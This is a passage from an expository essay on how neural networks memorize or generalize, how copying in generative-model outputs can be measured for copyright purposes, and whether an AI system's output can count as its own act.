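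The network gives the same correct answer to a training sum at epoch 1,400 and at epoch 14,000, but it recites the answer from memory at the earlier epoch and calculates it at the later one. Comparing an output with the training data therefore can't always show how a model produced it.

The task alone also doesn't determine which method a network uses. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that a change in training settings can produce a different internal circuit for the same sums. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the rotation speeds to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights give some speeds an early advantage.

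Large language models, by contrast, usually see most of their training text only about once. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in ten saved versions of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights. Its answers to test questions improved after its predictions of related training text had stopped improving. This happened at different times for different subjects, and mathematics and coding required much more memorized text than common-sense questions did. However, the researchers counted a text as memorized once the model predicted it well and steadily, which a model can also do with predictable text it has never seen. The results are therefore better evidence that the improvement came late than that the model first learned to recite its training text.

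### The same face from different photographs

A request for a new picture has many good answers, but researchers can still test whether the picture a model produces depends on particular training images. For *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained pairs of diffusion models on celebrity portraits. The two models in each pair shared no training photographs but started each new picture from the same random noise.

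| Photographs per model | What the two models generated |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near copies of photographs from their own training sets |
| 1,000 | Faces similar to a training photograph, with some distorted regions |
| 100,000 | Nearly the same face as each other, unlike the photographs in either set |

When the training set has 100,000 photographs, no single photograph can explain a generated face, because a model that never saw that photograph generates almost the same face. But the models have the same network design, and their training photographs share the general look of celebrity portraits, so the result does not show that the face is independent of photographers as a group.

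Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, tested how much a generated picture would change if one person or artist had been missing from the training data. Retraining a model without each artist in turn would take too much computation, so they trained separate components on different, overlapping parts of the data and averaged their predictions. To remove an artist, they switched off every component that had trained on that artist's work.

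The researchers built 24 of these systems, with training sets of 256 to 162,770 images, and recorded the largest change that any one removal caused. The change shrank as the training sets grew, whether they removed one image, all pictures of one person or all works by one artist. With simple black-and-white digits, 14 of 3,731 generated images did not change by a single pixel, whatever they removed. They also retrained 1,280 ordinary models, each without one image, and found the same trend on a small scale.

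A generated picture's resemblance to a training artwork was a poor guide to that artwork's influence on it. A system trained on 50,000 artworks generated a picture whose closest match was *View of Castel Gandolfo* by Thomas Jones, an eighteenth-century painter. When researchers removed all of Jones's work from the training data, the system generated almost the same picture. But in a system trained on only 1,336 artworks, removing the work of the painter linked to the closest match changed the picture considerably.

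Dai and Gifford suggest that such results could refute access, which a copyright owner has to establish in an infringement case. That seems wrong, because access means an opportunity to copy, and a company that trained on a painting had that opportunity. Their test can also miss real copying if two artists painted nearly the same scene. Dai and Gifford think redundancy of this kind explains their results. They also note that models trained on about a billion images still produce near copies, around one in a million.

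### New pictures from small patches

In theory, a diffusion model that met its training objective perfectly could only reproduce its training images. At each step, it would estimate which training image the noisy picture had come from and move the picture towards that image. As the picture got closer to one image, the estimate would become more certain, until the picture was a copy. Real models can produce new images because they don't meet the objective perfectly.

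Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain how one common design produces images that were not in its training data. A convolutional network adjusts each pixel using only nearby pixels, and applies the same rule across the whole picture. One corner can therefore come to resemble a patch from one training image while another corner comes to resemble a patch from a different image.

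The simplest example in "An Analytic Theory of Creativity in Convolutional Diffusion Models" has two training images, one all black and one all white. A model that fit this data perfectly could generate only those two images. A network that processes only the three-by-three square around each pixel can generate any pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of its square. Stripes two pixels wide, which appear in neither training image, satisfy this rule because six of the nine pixels in each square match the centre.

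Kamb and Ganguli turned this account into a formula that predicts a picture directly from the training images and the starting noise. They compared its predictions with the output of trained networks on small pictures of digits, clothes, faces and everyday objects. Agreement was typically between 0.89 and 0.96 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The formula also predicted mistakes such as trousers with three legs, which arise because each part of the picture is drawn without information about how many legs appear in distant parts.

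This partly supports the idea that an output is a collage, which Lee and colleagues reject. A trained network's pictures are close to what a program would make by looking up patches in the training images, although the network itself doesn't do this. In the last stages of generation, though, the patches are less than about five pixels across, normally too small to contain anything a photographer could own. Small patches may also explain the near-identical faces, because two collections of 100,000 portraits probably contain much the same patches even if they share no photograph.

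Many image generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect each other. For one such network, the agreement fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a formula that assumes pure memorization. Patches therefore explain some of what such a network generates, but no complete theory explains the rest.

### The window before copying starts

A network that generates new faces can start copying its training photographs if it is trained for longer. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale portraits. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 faces and counted a face as a copy if it was at least three times closer to one training photograph than to any other.

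One network began producing good faces after about 100,000 training steps, however many photographs it had. Copying began later, at a time that grew in proportion to the number of photographs, $n$:

$$\tau_{\text{good}}\approx100{,}000\qquad\qquad\tau_{\text{copy}}\approx300\,n$$

A network trained on 1,024 photographs began copying them after roughly 300,000 steps. It could produce good new faces from about 100,000 steps, so developers could stop training anywhere between those two points. With 8,192 photographs, the window lasts until about 2.5 million steps. If the time before copying stays proportional to the number of photographs, a network trained on fewer than about 330 starts copying before its faces are good.

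Larger collections of photographs delayed copying even when the researchers used every photograph at every step, so the delay can't be explained only by the network seeing each photograph less often. They think the network first learns smooth patterns that reflect the whole collection, and takes much longer to fit the sharp details that distinguish individual photographs.

These networks had at most 16 million weights, and the larger ones reached both stages sooner. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) conjectures that practical training sets are usually so large that developers stop training long before copying would begin. But the window describes the training set as a whole, so it is weaker evidence that a model won't copy a picture that appears in the set hundreds of times.

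### Counting new word sequences

Researchers can count how many of the n-grams (sequences of $n$ words or tokens) in a model's text never occur in its training data. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, illustrate this with letters. Suppose the training data consists of "hello" and "world", and a model writes "lloyd". Only one of its five letters, the "y", is new. Two of its four pairs are new ("oy" and "yd"), as are two of its three triples and both of its four-letter sequences. Long sequences are nearly always new, so the percentage of new n-grams means little unless it is compared with the percentage in human writing.

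The researchers applied the measure to Pythia 12B, a model trained on 334 billion tokens. For the human comparison, they used Reddit posts and scientific papers newer than the training data.

| Length of sequence | New in Pythia's text | New in human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

Pythia was slightly more original than people in its word pairs but less original in sequences of five or more tokens. Many of the long sequences that matched its training data were boilerplate, including a software licence that appears there about 45,000 times. Larger models produced less new text, as did settings that favour the most probable tokens. One such setting cut the share of new ten-token sequences to 71%.

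*How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found that smaller models' short sequences were less original than human text and their long ones more original, the reverse of what Merrill and colleagues later found in Pythia. The scale of the models and training data may explain the difference, but the choice of human text also matters. For their comparison, Merrill and colleagues first tried documents that Pythia's developers had set aside for testing. A quarter of these shared a 50-token sequence with the training data, so using them would have made people look less original than the model.

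New word sequences are not necessarily good ones. For *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), expert writers made 8,618 judgements about expressions in human and AI text. They judged about 91% of the quarter with the most unusual word sequences not creative, though creative expressions may simply be rare. Unusual wording was still associated with creativity overall. In text from open models, but not in human text, more unusual wording also tended to make less sense in context.

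These counts also miss copied content when the wording is new. GPT-4.1's retelling of a scene from *A Game of Thrones* could score as highly original even though its characters and events come from George R. R. Martin. The counts can also score a new idea as unoriginal because its wording is common. "The continents were once joined together" consists of ordinary words in an ordinary order, but the idea was startling when Alfred Wegener argued for it in 1912.

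### Tracing an output to documents

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that shows users where a model's output matches its training data, rather than counting the matches. It searches trillions of training tokens for the longest exact matches and ranks the documents that contain them. A reader who saw the novel's opening paragraph in passage (a) could use such a tool to identify the novel, if the developer had made its training data searchable.

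Small changes can hide a source from this kind of search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match and breaks a long snippet into short pieces that many documents share. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. Renaming variables is much like replacing words with synonyms, which would not be enough to avoid copyright infringement.

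*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) compares small patches of a generated image with patches of the training images. This matches how convolutional networks work more closely than comparing whole images does. But a training patch can resemble part of the output without having been necessary to produce it, as the Thomas Jones example illustrates for whole paintings.

Influence methods try to measure directly how a training document affects a model's answer. They estimate, without retraining the model, how the answer would change if the document had counted for slightly more or less in training. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) used this kind of method to compare factual questions with simple mathematics problems. It covered two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and 2.5 billion tokens of their training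 data.

For the factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions mostly depended on different documents. For the mathematics problems, the influential documents usually did not contain the answer but often demonstrated a method with a formula or code, and the same document tended to influence many problems of the same type. This pattern is consistent with the models recalling facts but applying procedures to solve mathematics problems. The evidence is limited because the influence scores are estimates, and the answers could have been in the much larger part of the training data that the study did not cover.

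### Proofs that nobody had written

A valid proof of an unsolved problem is evidence that a model can generalize, even if nobody searches its training data or examines its internals. A model can recite a proof only if it memorized the proof from its training data or found it in the prompt or on the web. If nobody had proved the theorem before, none of those sources contained a proof for the model to recite.

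The proof has to be valid for this to mean much. Passage (c), the false accusation against the director, was not in the training data either, but a model can produce any number of new false statements. A long proof fails if one essential step does not follow, so almost no possible sequence of steps is a valid proof. The addition network gives simpler evidence of the same kind. It had a 1 in 113 chance of guessing any one unseen sum, but guessing cannot explain how it got almost 9,000 of them right.

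When software generates many attempts at a proof and a proof checker picks out the one that works, the checker deserves some credit. But the model must have made valid steps far more likely than chance would. Random text would practically never contain a long valid proof, for the same reason that a model practically never recites a whole paragraph by luck.

The argument can fail in two ways. A problem is called "unsolved" when experts know of no proof, but someone may have published one in a forgotten paper or in another field's terms. The user may also have put the main idea in the prompt.

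Even when the argument succeeds, it applies only to the proof as a whole. The proof's parts may already be known, as Xie found for many of the methods in OpenAI's October manuscripts. A model could have memorized every method it used and still have had to discover that they could be combined. Earlier mathematicians did not write the proof, though they may deserve credit for the methods.

### Recitation and calculation in one output

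Memorization and generalization are separate mechanisms in the addition network. Nanda and colleagues could remove the rotation method and measure how well the network did on its training sums without it. But both mechanisms contribute to the same scores, and between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 the network gradually relied less on stored answers and more on rotation. Its answers to the training sums in that period came from a changing mixture of the two, with no single moment at which it switched from recall to calculation.

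An image network can come to depend more on its particular training images while still getting better at handling new ones. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of networks on separate sets of 1,024 portraits and had both networks in each pair generate faces from the same starting noise. As training went on, the faces first became more alike, then began to differ, even though both networks were still getting better at removing noise from photographs they had not seen.

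By the time the model performed best on unseen photographs, some generated faces had features closely resembling those in a particular training photograph, without copying it. The usual test for copies flagged fewer than one face in a thousand. Garnier-Brun and colleagues conclude that a model can generalize better while depending more on individual examples. They explain this by the order in which networks learn. Networks first learn coarse structure, which is much the same whichever photographs they see. The finer details they learn later depend increasingly on the particular photographs, so a generated face might get its proportions from the whole collection but its hairline from one person.

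A training set of 1,024 examples is small, and the effect may be weaker with companies' much larger training sets. Model size also matters. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), a model with 109 million weights had reached the memorization stage by epoch 125,000, while one with 63 million was only beginning to memorize.

Text from a model often visibly mixes recited and new material. A model can recite a software licence and then write a new program under it, or quote a standard theorem and then use it in a step that nobody had tried. The publishing-house answer contains both a recited paragraph, in passage (a), and a new summary, in (b), so a single verdict on the whole answer would be wrong about one of them.

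Even passage (a) is only partly recitation. A model that had never seen the novel could predict many of its small words from grammar, so a model reproducing the passage needs stored information mainly for the words that grammar makes unlikely. This doesn't weaken the novelist's claim to the paragraph, because she didn't invent the grammar either. Her claim rests on the choices that a reader, or a model without her book, could not have predicted.

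## Attempts to define a numerical threshold

Researchers can measure how far the novelist's paragraph exceeds what a model without her book could have predicted. Computer scientists have used this comparison, and several others, to propose measures that could replace legal phrases such as "substantially similar". *AMCR* (2025), the simplest of these, scores how similar a generated image is to a protected one and reports infringement if the score exceeds a threshold. Someone still has to decide what the score should measure and where the threshold should be. Four better-developed proposals measure different things and mostly leave the threshold for others to set.

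### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, combined copyright's requirements of access and similarity in one inequality. For each protected work, they imagine a "safe" model that trained without it. The real model is near access-free if, for every prompt $x$, every output $y$ and every protected work,

$$p(y\mid x)\le 2^{k}\cdot\text{safe}(y\mid x)$$

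The left side is the real model's probability of producing the output, and $\text{safe}(y\mid x)$ is the safe model's. $k$ is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the maximum allowed ratio between the two probabilities. With $k=10$, the real model can be at most about a thousand times as likely as the safe model to produce the output.

Suppose the safe model has a $10^{-21}$ chance of producing a particular 50-token passage from the novel, the highest chance that Cooper and colleagues measured for text a model had not seen. With $k=20$, the real model's chance is at most about $10^{-15}$, so the passage would almost certainly never appear. With $k=70$, the limit rises above 1, so it would allow the model to produce the passage every time. A useful $k$ therefore depends on how long and unpredictable the work is. Vyas and colleagues accept that poems and images need different values.

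They also show how to build such a model. A developer splits the training data in two so that each protected work is in only one half, and trains a model on each half. The combined model gives every output the lower of the two models' probabilities, scaled up so that they add to 1. Suppose each model reproduces one protected text half the time and otherwise produces new texts with the same probabilities as the other model. Neither model reproduces the other's protected text, so the lower probability for both protected texts is zero and the combined model never produces them. Every new text becomes twice as likely as in either original model, so $k=1$.

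In a version for existing models, software rejects any output that exceeds a chosen threshold $k$ and tries again. Vyas and colleagues tested this on an image generator after adding many copies of two extra pictures to its training data. With $k=500$, the software rejected 3.5% of the generator's pictures, and none of 2,000 accepted pictures was a copy. They estimate that a picture of this kind contains about 7,680 bits, so even with a factor of $2^{500}$, the chance of an exact copy stays below $2^{-7000}$.

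The copies had high ratios and the other pictures had low ones, with a gap between them, so any $k$ in the gap would have worked. But the researchers had planted duplicates of two pictures among thousands of unrelated ones. A picture that borrowed half of someone's composition would probably have fallen in the gap, and whether it counted as a copy would have depended on the choice of $k$.

### Too strict and too lenient

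The inequality resembles differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one item in a dataset can affect the result. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that copyright cannot be reduced to a bound of this kind, because the law often allows one work to influence another.

A model that had never trained on Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" would be very unlikely to write 2 Live Crew's parody of it, so a near access-free model could hardly ever write it either, even though the Supreme Court held that such a parody can be fair use. The same problem affects facts that appear in only one book. Elkin-Koren and colleagues show that letting the safe model study the song and learn only what it may lawfully use would not solve the problem, because the output also has to satisfy the inequality for every other protected work. If the safe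 model for one of those works had not learned from Orbison's song, the parody would again be too improbable.

The bound can also be too lenient. A model could be trained on Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince but not on the Lynn Goldsmith photograph they were based on. Excluding the photograph from the training data would then change nothing, and the model could reproduce Goldsmith's expression through Warhol's portraits while still satisfying the inequality. To prevent this, developers would have to find and remove everything derived from the photograph.

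Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, calls the charge of reducing copyright to privacy a straw man, since nobody proposed to replace copyright law with a formula. Cohen worries more about leniency than strictness, because a guarantee that is too strict can still be true. That is a fair defence of the bound as a precaution for developers, but it would not help a court, which has to avoid both finding infringement where there is none and missing it where it exists.

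Cohen also proves that a near access-free model can reveal its entire training set, because the inequality limits what each answer reveals but not what all the answers reveal together. Suppose the safe model answers every request with a random 0 or 1. A second model has stored a library as a string of bits, and answers request number 5 with the fifth bit. It always gives that bit, while the safe model gives it half the time, so $k$ is only 1. Anyone who asks for every bit in turn can copy the whole library.

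Nobody would build that model, and Cohen thinks near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings. But experiments by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, which Cohen describes, provide some practical evidence of the weakness. An image generator with a similar filter, given a target picture's original caption, reproduced the picture in 0.40% of single attempts. Making many attempts and keeping the closest result raised the success rate to 13.64%. The filter differed from the published one, so the experiments are not conclusive.

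Researchers still use the idea. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) compares a model with one trained only on permissively licensed text and caps the total difference between them, in bits, over a whole response. This stops small amounts of copying from adding up within one response, but Cohen's library could still leak across many responses.

There is also a simpler, legal objection to the bound. Cohen quotes Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann's point that someone who copied a work cannot defend themselves by saying they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen agrees, and concludes that the bound helps only by making similar outputs rare, not by providing a defence when one appears.

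### The clean room

Cohen's own proposal starts from a practice in the software industry. A company that wants to imitate a rival's program gives its engineers a description of what the program does but never lets them see the code. Any resemblance between their version and the original then comes from independent creation.

Cohen imagines a user working with a model whose training data contained neither a given work nor anything derived from it. The user is blameless if their chance of producing something substantially similar to the work in that setting is at most a small number $\beta$. A training method is clean if every blameless user's chance of copying with the real model is at most another small number, $\kappa$. Roughly, for every protected work,

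$$\Pr[\text{copying without the work}]\le\beta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\Pr[\text{copying with the real model}]\le\kappa$$

The user who asked about a publishing house would almost never have received the novel's paragraph from a model that had not been trained on the novel. The recitation in passage (a) is therefore the developer's failure, not the user's. A user who pastes in the paragraph and asks for it back would copy it whether or not the model had been trained on the novel.

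Cohen proves that developers can give this guarantee by training with differential privacy on a "golden" dataset, in which at most one item derives from any copyrighted work. The final risk is then about

$$\kappa\approx e^{\varepsilon}N\beta$$

where $N$ is the number of copyrighted works that the dataset gives access to, and $\varepsilon$ limits how much one item can affect the model. In Cohen's example, $\varepsilon=5$ and $N=200{,}000$, which makes the multiplier about 30 million. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a 10% risk of copying, and would need a $\beta$ of about $3\times10^{-9}$. Stephen King, who might accept one in a billion, would need about $3\times10^{-17}$. (Cohen gives $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-15}$, which seem to leave out the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$.)

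Cohen conjectures that a conscientious writer can achieve a $\beta$ of $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-9}$. On the corrected figures, even the toast writer needs a $\beta$ near $10^{-9}$, and that guarantees only that no more than one toast in ten will infringe. King would do better to write without the model, as Cohen suggests. The true risk for a toast is probably much lower, because the formula adds up the risk from all 200,000 works as if a toast might resemble any of them.

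The main failure is that nobody, including the user, can check $\beta$, because it describes what someone would have written with a model that does not exist. Cohen strongly believes that people can avoid copying works they know, but admits to having no good argument for this. Getting enough golden data is also a problem. Cohen thinks a dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but calls one large enough to train a major model from scratch "hopeless".

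The definition also takes "substantially similar" as given. It limits how often users cross that line without helping anyone decide where the line is.

### What the original saves

Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022), in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, tried to measure similarity itself. The copyright owner writes the shortest computer program that can produce the disputed work with the original available. The defendant writes the shortest program that can do it without the original's protected parts. Both may freely use a shared background of facts, ideas and older works that nobody owns. The score is the difference in cost:

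$$\text{similarity}=C(\text{without the original})-C(\text{with the original})$$

The quantity $C$ is the program's length in bits plus the logarithm of its running time. The second term raises $C$ for programs that try every possible text until one fits.

Suppose passage (a) is 100 tokens long and each token takes 15 bits to write down. Without the novel, a simple program needs about 1,500 bits for the text alone. With the novel, it needs only an instruction to copy the first paragraph, which takes perhaps 100 bits. The score is the difference, about 1,400 bits. Compressing the text would lower the score, but copying would still save many bits.

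Suppose a contest rule has only eight sensible wordings, and the defendant used the same one as the plaintiff. The defendant's program can list all eight and pick one using three bits, so the score is about three even though the texts are identical. Copyright's merger rule therefore follows from the formula without a special exception.

Scheffler and colleagues apply the same reasoning to *Feist*. The telephone listings are part of the background, so neither program has to contain them. Both programs need a long list of which entries to include, and access to Rural's directory does not shorten that list. The score is therefore close to zero despite the 1,309 matching entries. A mechanical translation of a novel, by contrast, would share almost no words with the original but still score high, because a program with access to the novel needs only instructions for translating it.

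The weakest point is the background, which both sides have to agree on first. In Thomson Reuters v. Ross, the parties disagreed about how much of a headnote's wording belonged to its editor. Ross would score near zero if all of that wording were included in the background and high if it were left out, so the parties would have to settle their main dispute before running the test. Elkin-Koren and colleagues say the framework overlooks the separation of protected from unprotected material. It is fairer to say that the framework leaves this to the court, as its designers intended, but this is often the hardest part of the case.

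There is also no general method for finding the shortest possible program, so in practice the score would compare the best programs the two sides had managed to write. If both programs were very long, a party could hide extra material in them.

Scheffler and colleagues set no threshold. They apply their framework to six court cases and find that it agrees with every ruling, but in all six the court found no infringement on the point they modelled. The cases therefore show that winning defendants had low scores, but not how high a score has to be before a defendant should lose.

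### The user's share

The fourth measure compares an output with the user's prompt. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, calculate how surprising the output is to a model that has no prompt, $I(y)$, and how surprising it is once the model has the prompt, $I(y\mid x)$. The user's share is the part of the surprise that the prompt removes:

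$$\text{share}=\frac{I(y)-I(y\mid x)}{I(y)}$$

An output's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability. If an article has 600 bits of surprise without the prompt and 540 with it, the prompt accounts for 60 bits, or 10%. In real ChatGPT conversations, the prompt accounted for 92.86% in one request to edit a text and 16.14% in one request for creative writing.

The measure agreed with human judges on 95.93% of 1,500 pairs of outputs, but the study's design made agreement more likely. The instructions told the judges to define human contribution as the share of information that came from the user, which is the measure's own definition. Xie and colleagues also left out any pair whose scores differed by less than 0.1. The result shows that people can apply the definition and get similar answers, but it doesn't establish that the definition captures authorship. Xie and colleagues themselves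 warn against equating information with creativity.

A long prompt with little creative content exposes the problem. Suppose the user who supplied 10% of the article adds eight codes, each made of ten random letters and digits, and tells the model to include them. Each code contains about 52 bits, so the eight add about 414. The model would almost never produce them unprompted but copies them easily on request. The user's share becomes

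$$\frac{60+414}{600+414}\approx47\%$$

although the user has contributed nothing more to the article than some gibberish. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026) tested padding of this kind, using eight random IDs, and found that it can inflate the score of an article generated from only a title. A polished human draft gains nothing from the same trick, since its score is already high.

Xie and colleagues had tried two other ways of cheating, telling the model to choose rare words or to mimic human writing, and found little effect. Unlike the codes, those instructions add no information for the model to copy.

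Pasted text is harder to spot than random codes. If a user pastes in someone else's article and asks the assistant to polish it, the prompt may account for more than 90% of the result, even though the user wrote none of the article. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* attributes such failures to the assumption that the information in a prompt is the person's own contribution.

The measure can also miss real contributions. *What Makes Creation Human?* suggests that when AI makes options easy to generate, people may contribute more by selecting, rejecting and redirecting them. Even under a measure that counted selection, Jason Allen's choice of one picture from the roughly 2,500 that Midjourney made for him would count for only about 11 bits. That figure depends only on the number of options, so it would be the same whether Allen chose with great skill or at random.

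The share also depends on settings unrelated to the user. Xie and colleagues found that it generally falls when a model's output is more random, even if the prompt stays the same. Two people who typed the same prompt could therefore own different fractions of the results because the companies providing their models chose different settings.

### Four measures of the same outputs

These proposals measure different things, so they can rank the same outputs differently. The entries below are rough estimates based on the definitions. The last row shows the article with eight random codes.

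| Output | How much likelier the source made it | Would the user copy without the source in training? | Bits saved by the source's protected wording | User's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The novel's paragraph, which the user did not request | Enormously | No | Many | Low |
| The same paragraph, which the user pasted in | Hardly at all | Yes | Many | Nearly 100% |
| An alphabetical list of facts, recited from the only book that has it | Enormously | No | Almost none | Low |
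| A new article with random codes | Hardly at all | No | Almost none | About half |

Near access-freeness and Scheffler and colleagues' score both flag a protected paragraph that a model recites from its training data. Only near access-freeness flags a recited list of unprotected facts, and only Scheffler and colleagues' score flags a protected paragraph that the model copies from the prompt. Vyas and colleagues note that the $k$ in near access-freeness corresponds to Scheffler and colleagues' score, but the correspondence fails in these last two cases.

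Researchers have also proposed other measures. *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization* (2024) measures a work's originality by its average distance from what a model typically generates. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) compares everything a model tends to produce with everything an artist tends to produce. On that measure, a model could look very distinct from a novelist even if it recited a paragraph of her work once in a million answers.

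### A vague boundary or a missing one

A numerical threshold can be useful even where a boundary is vague, as long as the distinction depends on the quantity being measured. Nobody can name the minute when evening becomes night, but noon and midnight are clear cases, and people agree that they differ in the amount of light. A government that wants drivers to use their headlights can therefore pick a time, and the choice will be arbitrary but sensible. However, even a very precise light meter cannot show whether it is Tuesday, because the day of the week does not depend on the amount of light.

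Substantial similarity has a vague boundary. Passage (a) is clearly on one side and an independently written summary is on the other. The 587 headnotes that Judge Bibas thought a jury could decide either way, for example, fall in between. Once a court has set aside the unprotected parts of a work, taking more of what remains generally counts towards infringement, so a threshold somewhere in the middle would at least separate more copying from less.

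A numerical threshold is easier to justify for whether a model copied at all than for whether it copied substantially. *Probabilistic Analysis of Copyright Disputes and Generative AI Safety* (2024) notes that courts use similarity both as evidence of copying and to judge whether the copying was substantial, which is a separate requirement. Whether copying took place is a question of fact. Except with short phrases, a model is so much more likely to produce text it has memorized than text it has never seen that a court could set the threshold almost anywhere between the two probabilities and reach the same verdict.

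*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* tries to replace degrees of transformation with a yes-or-no test. Under this test, an output infringes a work if the system could not have generated the output without that work in its training data. But a language model that picks tokens at random can in principle generate almost any text, so applying the test to a real model would still require a threshold for how improbable an output must be before it counts as impossible.

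These measures do not set a boundary for authorship. Near access-freeness gives the novelist no grounds for complaint about the false accusation in passage (c), Scheffler and colleagues' score is close to zero for every source, and the user's share is low. More precise values would not help anyone choose among the remaining candidates for authorship.

### Clear lines or case-by-case judgment

An arbitrary threshold can still be useful. Ending copyright 70 years after the author's death is arbitrary, but it works because anyone can check the date. Similarity is much harder to check, and Elkin-Koren and colleagues note that vague copyright standards lead to inconsistent rulings and deter people from lawful uses. The problem is particularly bad for users of AI systems, who often don't know which works a model trained on and have no practical way to find out whether an output infringes one of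 them.

Judging each case individually, as Bibas did with the headnotes, is also too slow for a service that produces millions of answers a day.

But wording is easier to manipulate than a date of death. If the law allowed anyone to copy up to 49 tokens in a row, a copyist would change every fiftieth. If it gave copyright to users who supplied half of an output's information, they would paste in random codes to reach that share. A fixed length would also miss short but important passages. Elkin-Koren and colleagues cite "E.T. Phone Home" as a phrase so central to its source that copying it may be unlawful, while a long list of facts may be free to copy. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) concludes that substantial similarity cannot "be reduced to a simple formula" that works across different kinds of work.

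Some thresholds also have little to do with authorship. Xie and colleagues offer a second version of their measure for texts whose prompt is unknown. It needs a cut-off for how surprising an output can be before a given prompt no longer plausibly explains it. They set the cut-off one standard deviation above each model's average, which gives 0.5496 for Llama 3 and 0.4155 for Mixtral. These values are reasonable descriptions of how the two models write, but a court would need another reason to use them to decide who owns a text.

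A clear line works better when it applies to something people can count. Cohen proposes that the developer should pay for an infringing output if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts for both sides could examine the data and testify about it, and no one would have to determine what the user was thinking. They might still argue about which items in the data derive from the work, but that dispute is narrower than one over whether the user was blameless.

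Mistakes at the threshold also matter more in copyright law than in software. A filter set at $k=500$ treats two almost identical pictures differently if they fall on opposite sides of the line. Vyas and colleagues offer a smoother version that accepts borderline pictures with some probability. This is fine for software, because a user who loses a harmless picture soon gets another, but a judge cannot decide a borderline lawsuit by lottery. A writer who lost the copyright in her book because her share came to 49% instead of 50% could reasonably object that so small a difference should not decide the matter.

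## Whether an output is the AI system's own act

Passage (c) contains a false accusation that the publisher's director stole royalties, and a company can be liable for that accusation even if no one there intended it. The AI system might itself have made the accusation, which would make it the author in the third sense, the agent whose act the output is.

### What makes something an act

Suppose someone's coffee ends up on a stranger's laptop. Whether this was that person's act could depend on five things:

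- **Causal origin.** The coffee came from the person's cup and not from a leaking pipe.
- **Control.** The person could have kept the cup upright.
- **Intention.** In a 1971 essay, the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that an event is someone's act if they meant to do it under at least one description. A person who deliberately empties a cup that they think contains tea has spilled the coffee. A person whose arm somebody jogged has not.
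- **Responsiveness to reasons.** John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), divide this into recognizing reasons and acting on them. They require a regular pattern of recognition but only some capacity to act accordingly. A vandal who sees the laptop and pours anyway is still responsible if a strong enough reason would have stopped them.
- **Ability to answer for the act.** The person can explain, apologize and pay for the laptop. This matters more for blame than for agency, since a dog that jumps at the cup has done something but cannot answer for it.

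Novelty bears mainly on causal origin. The accusation in (c) appears in no source, so the system did not merely relay it. But novelty is not enough to make an output an act. Students who roll dice to pick each word also produce new sentences, and nobody would call those sentences the dice's act. Novelty isn't necessary either, since a kidnapper who copies a ransom note word for word from a novel has still made a threat.

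A new and valid proof is better evidence of agency than a new sentence, because a system that reliably finds such proofs responds to logical reasons, at least in its output. It might still not respond to moral reasons, such as the harm a false accusation does.

### Tools, roles, agents and groups

On one view, an AI system is a tool and its output is the act of whoever uses or supplies it. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in 2010 that people are responsible for everything robots do because people design, own and operate them. Her best argument is that treating a machine as responsible lets its owners shift blame onto it. This is a good practical reason to hold people responsible, but it does not show that the machine does nothing of its own, because an owner can be responsible for what another agent does, as when a guard dog chooses to bite someone.

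*Role play with large language models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, compares a chatbot to an actor. In one example, a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. The chatbot was playing the part of someone with an object in mind, but had not settled on one at the start.

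Regenerating an answer also helps to show whether the model based a statement on stored information or made it up. If the model has learned that the director was convicted, perhaps from an unreliable website, the same charge should keep coming back. If the charge changes from one attempt to the next, the model was not expressing a settled view about the director. Passage (c) was probably made up. If so, the system produced the accusation, but it is hard to find an intention to make that particular one.

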